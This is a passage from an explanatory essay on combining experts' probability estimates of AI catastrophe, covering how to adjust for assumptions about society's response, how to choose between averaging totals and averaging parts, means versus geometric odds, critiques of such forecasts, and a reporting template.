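The formula also assumes that a response is equally likely however dangerous AI is, so in the earlier model with two kinds of world it gives 10.9% instead of the correct 8.5%. It can also give impossible results. Dividing a given-response estimate of 40% by 0.3, for example, gives a no-response risk of 133%. One way to fix this is to apply the 0.3 to the accumulated hazard, as in Gan's model, which gives 82%. But an expert who still sees a 40% risk after a response may not believe that responses remove 70% of the danger, in which case 0.3 is the wrong number to use for that expert.

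Adjusting r and e cannot correct for a difference in the event or deadline being estimated, so an estimate of extinction by 2100 and an estimate of a takeover within a year belong in separate tables.

Since r and e are both uncertain, the analyst should try other values. The response effects that experts gave for particular safeguards and mitigations, none of them for extinction, mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.6. Here is the four-expert mean for that range, under each reading of the 15%:

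| Response probability | Response effect | No-response | All-things-considered | Given-response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3 | 13.1% | 13.6% | 20.6% |
| 50% | 0.3 | 10.4% | 11.7% | 16.1% |
| 80% | 0.3 | 7.7% | 9.8% | 11.5% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 13.1% | 13.4% | 15.4% |
| 50% | 0.6 | 11.7% | 12.4% | 13.7% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 10.2% | 11.4% | 11.9% |

The results range from 7.7% to 20.6%. The plain mean of 13.8% falls inside that range, but it doesn't correspond to any consistent set of assumptions about the four experts.

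A ministry judging the response would instead convert the estimates to two kinds, risk without the response and risk with it. If we read the 15% as an all-things-considered estimate and set r = 0.5 and e = 0.3, the mean is 18.0% without the response and 5.4% with it.

### Averaging totals or averaging parts

Estimates don't need to be converted if every expert gives the probability that society responds, the risk if it does, and the risk if it doesn't. The analyst then has to choose whether to average the experts' total risks or to average each component first and compute a total from those averages. The two methods can give very different results.

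| | Response probability | Risk without response | Risk with response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90% | 50% | 10% | 14% |
| Expert B | 10% | 10% | 1% | 9.1% |
| Average | 50% | 30% | 5.5% | 11.6% |

The average of the two totals is 11.6%. Computing a total from the averaged parts gives (0.5 × 5.5%) + (0.5 × 30%), or 17.8%, which is higher than either expert's own total.

The extra risk comes from mixing A's and B's opinions. Averaging each part separately gives the same result as averaging four forecasts: A's, B's, and two hypothetical ones that mix their views. Combining B's lower estimate of the danger with A's greater confidence in society gives 1.9%. Combining A's higher estimate of the danger with B's lower confidence in society gives 46%. The mean of 14%, 9.1%, 1.9% and 46% is 17.8%.

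Whether to average the totals or the parts depends on whether someone could reasonably hold the combination of views behind the 46% hybrid. The analyst can find out by asking A how likely a response would be if the danger were as small as B thinks, and asking B how likely it would be if the danger were as large as A thinks. If A's answer drops to 10% and B's rises to 90%, they agree about how society would respond to a given level of danger and differ only about AI. The hybrids then don't represent a reasonable view, and the analyst should average the totals. If neither answer changes, their disagreement about politics is separate from their disagreement about AI. Someone could then reasonably trust A on AI and B on politics, so averaging the parts is reasonable.

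Averaging parts also makes sense when different people know about different parts. *Aggregating Causal Judgments* (Bradley, Dietrich and List, 2014) gives the example of an aid agency that wants to estimate the risk of famine. The agency should rely most on climatologists for the chance of low rainfall, on agricultural experts for the crop yield that would follow, and on political scientists for the chance of conflict. It can't do this by averaging everyone's probability of famine, because each person then gets one weight for everything. For AI, political scientists' estimates could get most of the weight for the response probability, and AI researchers' estimates could get most of the weight for the two risks.

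Bradley and colleagues want experts to agree on which factors influence which before anyone averages their estimates. If the experts can't agree, *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020) suggests merging their models wherever the models are compatible. It treats an expert who is torn between several models as several experts, each with part of the original weight. For example, a forecaster who is unsure whether a pause would reduce the risk or backfire could count as two experts.

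Averaging totals can also create a connection between danger and response that no expert believes exists. Suppose one expert gives an 80% chance that alignment is hard and an 80% chance that society responds, while another gives 20% for each. Both think the two are unrelated. Averaging their probabilities for each combination of difficulty and response produces a forecast in which society responds in 68% of cases where alignment is hard and 32% of cases where it is easy. Bradley and colleagues prove the same thing for drought and political instability, and conclude that when every expert accepts for causal reasons that two factors are independent, analysts should preserve that independence.

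The order in which a survey asks about the parts matters too. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013) gives an example in which two people consider two related events. Averaging their probabilities for the first event, and then for the second event given the first, implies a 52.5% chance of the second. Averaging their probabilities for the second event directly gives 63%, although neither person has changed any belief. Pennock and Wellman prove that every rule for pooling the parts separately has this flaw, unless it always adopts one expert's probabilities or sometimes departs from a probability that all the experts share.

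People may also be bad at estimating the probability of each step. Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that it may be hard to imagine learning that an earlier step has happened, so people may treat the steps as less connected than they are. The forecasting-contest essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* reports a survey based on Carlsmith's six steps. When asked directly for the chance that an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, supposing that human-level AI is built, the 42 respondents gave an average of 23.2%. Multiplying their average answers to the six steps gave 18.7%. For the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Part of the gap may come from respondents whose own answers were inconsistent, rather than from averaging the answers before multiplying them.

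The purpose of the estimate can determine how to combine A and B. Someone betting on catastrophe should normally use the 11.6%, since it averages two complete forecasts that people actually hold. Someone judging the response should average the risks under each imposed response, which gives 30% and 5.5%, and keep those two averages separate.

A third user might want to know what to believe after seeing society respond. Even the 5.5% is wrong for this purpose, because A gave the response a 90% chance and B gave it 10%, so seeing it happen is evidence that A is the better forecaster. A's 10% should now get nine times the weight of B's 1%, which makes the pooled risk 9.1%. If society doesn't respond, B's estimate gets nine times the weight of A's, and the pooled risk is 14%. As in the model with two kinds of world, the difference between these two figures doesn't measure the effect of the response.

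### What separate answers leave open

Published sources often give a total risk in one place and a response probability in another. These two numbers are not enough to calculate the risk without a response. For example, the 2023 survey of AI researchers gives a median estimate of 5% for the total risk, and the LEAP panel gives a 50% chance of a restricted release by 2030. Even if both numbers came from the same person and described a response that mattered, the risk without a response could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

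If 5 of 100 possible futures end in catastrophe and society does not respond in 50, the risk of catastrophe without a response is between zero and 10%. It is 10% if all 5 catastrophes are among those 50 futures, and zero if none are. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives a general rule for two events whose overlap is unknown: the chance that at least one happens is no smaller than the larger probability and no greater than the sum. Here, that chance is between 50% and 55%, so the chance of both no response and catastrophe is between 0% and 5%, which is at most a tenth of the no-response futures.

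If someone puts the total risk at T and the chance that society responds at r, their estimate of the risk without a response can be at most T ÷ (1 − r), capped at 100%. It must be at least (T − r) ÷ (1 − r), or zero if that is negative. The upper limit rises quickly as a response becomes more likely. With a total of 5% and a 90% chance of a response, the risk without one could be as high as 50%. Readers can therefore infer little from a low total about how dangerous someone thinks neglect would be if that person is confident that society will respond.

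Extra assumptions narrow the range of possible no-response estimates. In the 5% example, if the response can't make things worse, the no-response estimate is between 5% and 10%. If the response effect is 0.3, the estimate is 7.7%. A survey can avoid these assumptions by adding one question about the chance that catastrophe happens *and* society hasn't responded. If the answer were 4%, the risk would be 8% without a response and 2% with one.

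More detailed answers also help an analyst judge the experts. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes someone who wants to know which state Richard Nixon lives in and suspects that professors are eccentric. For each state, he asks two professors how likely it is that Nixon lives there and is an extraterrestrial, and how likely it is that he lives there and isn't. He gives no weight to a professor who takes the extraterrestrial possibility seriously. If he had asked only about the state, he couldn't have told the two professors apart. Likewise, an expert's 5% estimate of catastrophe might look sensible until a breakdown shows that it depends on a world treaty the expert considers certain by next year.

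### Means, medians and odds

After converting the estimates, the analyst still has to choose a rule for pooling them. The mean and the median are familiar options, and the main alternative is the *geometric mean of odds*. The *odds* of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. For n experts, the analyst multiplies their odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back to a probability. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that this is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds.

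For the four converted estimates, with the 15% read as all-things-considered, the mean is 11.7%, the median 11.5% and the geometric result 10.2%. Different readings of the 15% produce a much wider range, from 10.4% to 16.1%. But when experts disagree widely, the choice of combining rule can matter more than anything else. The two sides of the 2023 collaboration ended with medians of 20% and 0.12%, which give a mean of 10.1% and a geometric result of 1.7%.

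Tammet and colleagues argue that the right rule for combining estimates depends on how the estimates arose. They built simulated worlds in which they knew the origin of each report, and checked which rule recovered the true probability. Averaging is right when one of several alternative cases applies and each report describes one case. The geometric mean of the odds is right when, for instance, the reports all repeat the same evidence. Multiplying the odds without taking a root is right when the reports rest on independent evidence and the experts started from even odds. For reports of 30% and 80%, these three rules give 55%, 57% and 63%. AI experts read many of the same papers, so multiplying their odds would count the same evidence many times.

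The 2023 disagreement looks most like a set of alternative cases, because the two sides held different views of how the world works and at most one can be roughly right. Someone who can't tell which should use the mean of the two estimates.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an arithmetic argument for using the mean. Suppose exactly one of three things must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. The geometric method gives every outcome 32.5%, so the probabilities add up to less than 100%. The same problem arises with the estimates of Experts A and B. Pooling their total probabilities geometrically gives 11.3%, but separately pooling their probabilities for catastrophes that follow a response and for those that don't, then adding the results, gives 7.7%. The mean gives 11.6% either way. This is a strong reason to prefer the mean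 when an estimate has to be split by how society reacts.

The geometric method has a different advantage: it handles new evidence consistently. Suppose A and B learn that society has responded. If an analyst averages their complete forecasts and then updates on the news, the result is 9.1%. If A and B update first and the analyst then averages, it is 5.5%. Geometric pooling of the complete forecasts gives 3.2% either way. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that no formula can pass both tests. It also reports that the statistician Dennis Lindley and others have criticized the tests because a pooled probability isn't any one person's belief and needn't behave like one.

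The evidence on which method works better is mixed. One commenter on the essay against log odds simulated well-calibrated experts who had each followed the same developing story up to a different point. Averaging log odds did better because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who had followed the story for longer. The commenter added that medians and log odds have also done better on single yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. But *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that log-odds averaging did not consistently beat the ordinary mean in tests of an AI forecasting system. None of this evidence involves events as rare as extinction.

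Careless answers affect each method of combining estimates differently. Another commenter imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who says one in ten. The mean is one in 100, high enough to make the ticket a bargain. In a risk survey, the careless answer is often 50%, meaning "no idea". If four people say 5% and a fifth says 50%, the mean is 14%, the geometric mean of odds gives 8.7%, and the median is 5%. But a single answer of exactly 0% pulls the geometric result to zero. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* avoided this by changing every 0% in its survey to 1% and every 100% to 99%, which is a large change if someone who answered 0% meant one in a million.

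That essay's headline estimate is about 1.6%, far below the 18.7% from the same answers. The essay argues that each step is uncertain over a wide range and that a low value at any one step makes the whole product low, so low-risk worlds outnumber high-risk ones. This can be true without lowering the risk that a decision-maker faces. If nine possible worlds in ten have a 1% risk and the tenth has a 60% risk, most worlds are quite safe, but the overall chance of catastrophe is 6.9%, and an insurer should set its price by that figure. The essay recommends spending more on finding out which kind of world this is, and that advice holds whichever figure the report gives first.

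The median isn't moved by a few extreme answers, but it also ignores how worried the worried people are. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts' disagreement about severity was greatest in the tails, where a few people determine the mean. It is sensible to use the mean for bets and expected losses, report the median beside it as the typical expert's view, and decide how to calculate the headline figure before looking at the answers.

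### The objection that pooling doesn't help

Narayanan and Kapoor would not combine these estimates at all. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a trusted theory or a personal track record, and that none of these is available for extinction by AI. Without them, forecasters can only guess, and their guesses differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the 75th percentile estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th percentile estimate among superforecasters.

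They also show that a good record would be weak evidence of accuracy on very small risks. They calculate that if two forecasters knew the true probability of everything, but one never gave a number below 1%, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to tell them apart with a logarithmic score, and a trillion with the squared-error score. A forecaster could therefore overstate one-in-a-million risks ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent record.

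Pooling estimates may not help, in their view, because most forecasters may share the same biases. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. Respondents to the next survey may then anchor on the published medians, so their answers could converge without anyone learning anything.

Averaging forecasts doesn't remove an error that all the forecasters share. Suppose 100 forecasters each make a random error of about ten points, and all of them are also five points too high. Averaging shrinks the random error to about one point but leaves the five-point error unchanged. An unstated assumption about society is a shared error of this kind. If everyone leaves out society's response, the average of 1,000 answers is a precise estimate of the risk without a response, mislabeled as an estimate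 of the actual risk.

Molly Hickman, who works for Metaculus, defends the forecasts in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). Hickman argues that probabilities let people describe their expectations with more nuance, reason about things without clear precedent and stake their reputations on their predictions. Hickman also says that much of the value for policymakers lies in identifying the precursors of a catastrophe. The argument about reputation is weak for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to credit a correct one, but it is much stronger for forecasts of precursors and of society's response.

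Narayanan and Kapoor's essay concludes that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that are helpful even if the risk is negligible. A reader objected that uncertainty also leaves open a high risk, and asked why the policies shouldn't have to be helpful in that case too. Narayanan and Kapoor have an answer of sorts, which is that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a principle about government, and someone can reject it and still accept everything they say about forecasting.

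Their objection also applies to the conversions in this section. The response probability of 0.5 and the effect of 0.3 are judgments, and putting them into a formula doesn't make them reliable. Converting the estimates and varying these two numbers shows how much the answer depends on them, which a simple average hides. An official can then use the threshold method of Lempert and colleagues. The official doesn't need a better estimate for a policy that is worthwhile at both 7.7% and 20.6%, but the four experts' estimates can't settle whether a policy is worthwhile if it is so only above 15%.

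Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence clearly, not to stop publishing. They praise the 2022 tournament for doing this and say policymakers should ignore surveys that present only aggregate numbers.

### A reporting template

The entries below are for the four experts, with an invented event and response filled in.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and period | AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity by the end of 2050 |
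| Response | A binding international limit on AI training, in force by the end of 2030 |
| Baseline without it | Current laws and commercial safety work continue; weaker measures may follow |
| People | Four experts, how the organisers chose them, and how many others declined |
| Original answers | 30% no-response; 8% all-things-considered; 2% given-response; 15% unstated |
| Converted to | All-things-considered |
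| Conversion assumptions | Response probability 50%; response effect 0.3; response equally likely whether the danger is mild or severe |
| Treatment of unstated answers | Read as all-things-considered; the mean is 10.4% if no-response and 16.1% if given-response |
| Order of pooling | Totals, because the experts did not all supply the parts |
| Pooled result | Mean 11.7%; median 11.5%; geometric mean of odds 10.2% |
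| Spread of converted answers | 4.3% to 19.5% |
| Mean under other assumptions | 7.7% to 20.6%, for response probabilities of 20–80% and effects of 0.3–0.6 |
| Reasons | Each expert's written explanation, with the exact question |

Journalists and ministers will mostly quote one sentence, so the analyst should write it for them and put the assumption inside it:

Four experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 average about 12% after allowing for a 50% chance of a binding limit on AI training that would remove 70% of the risk. Other reasonable assumptions give averages from 8% to 21%.
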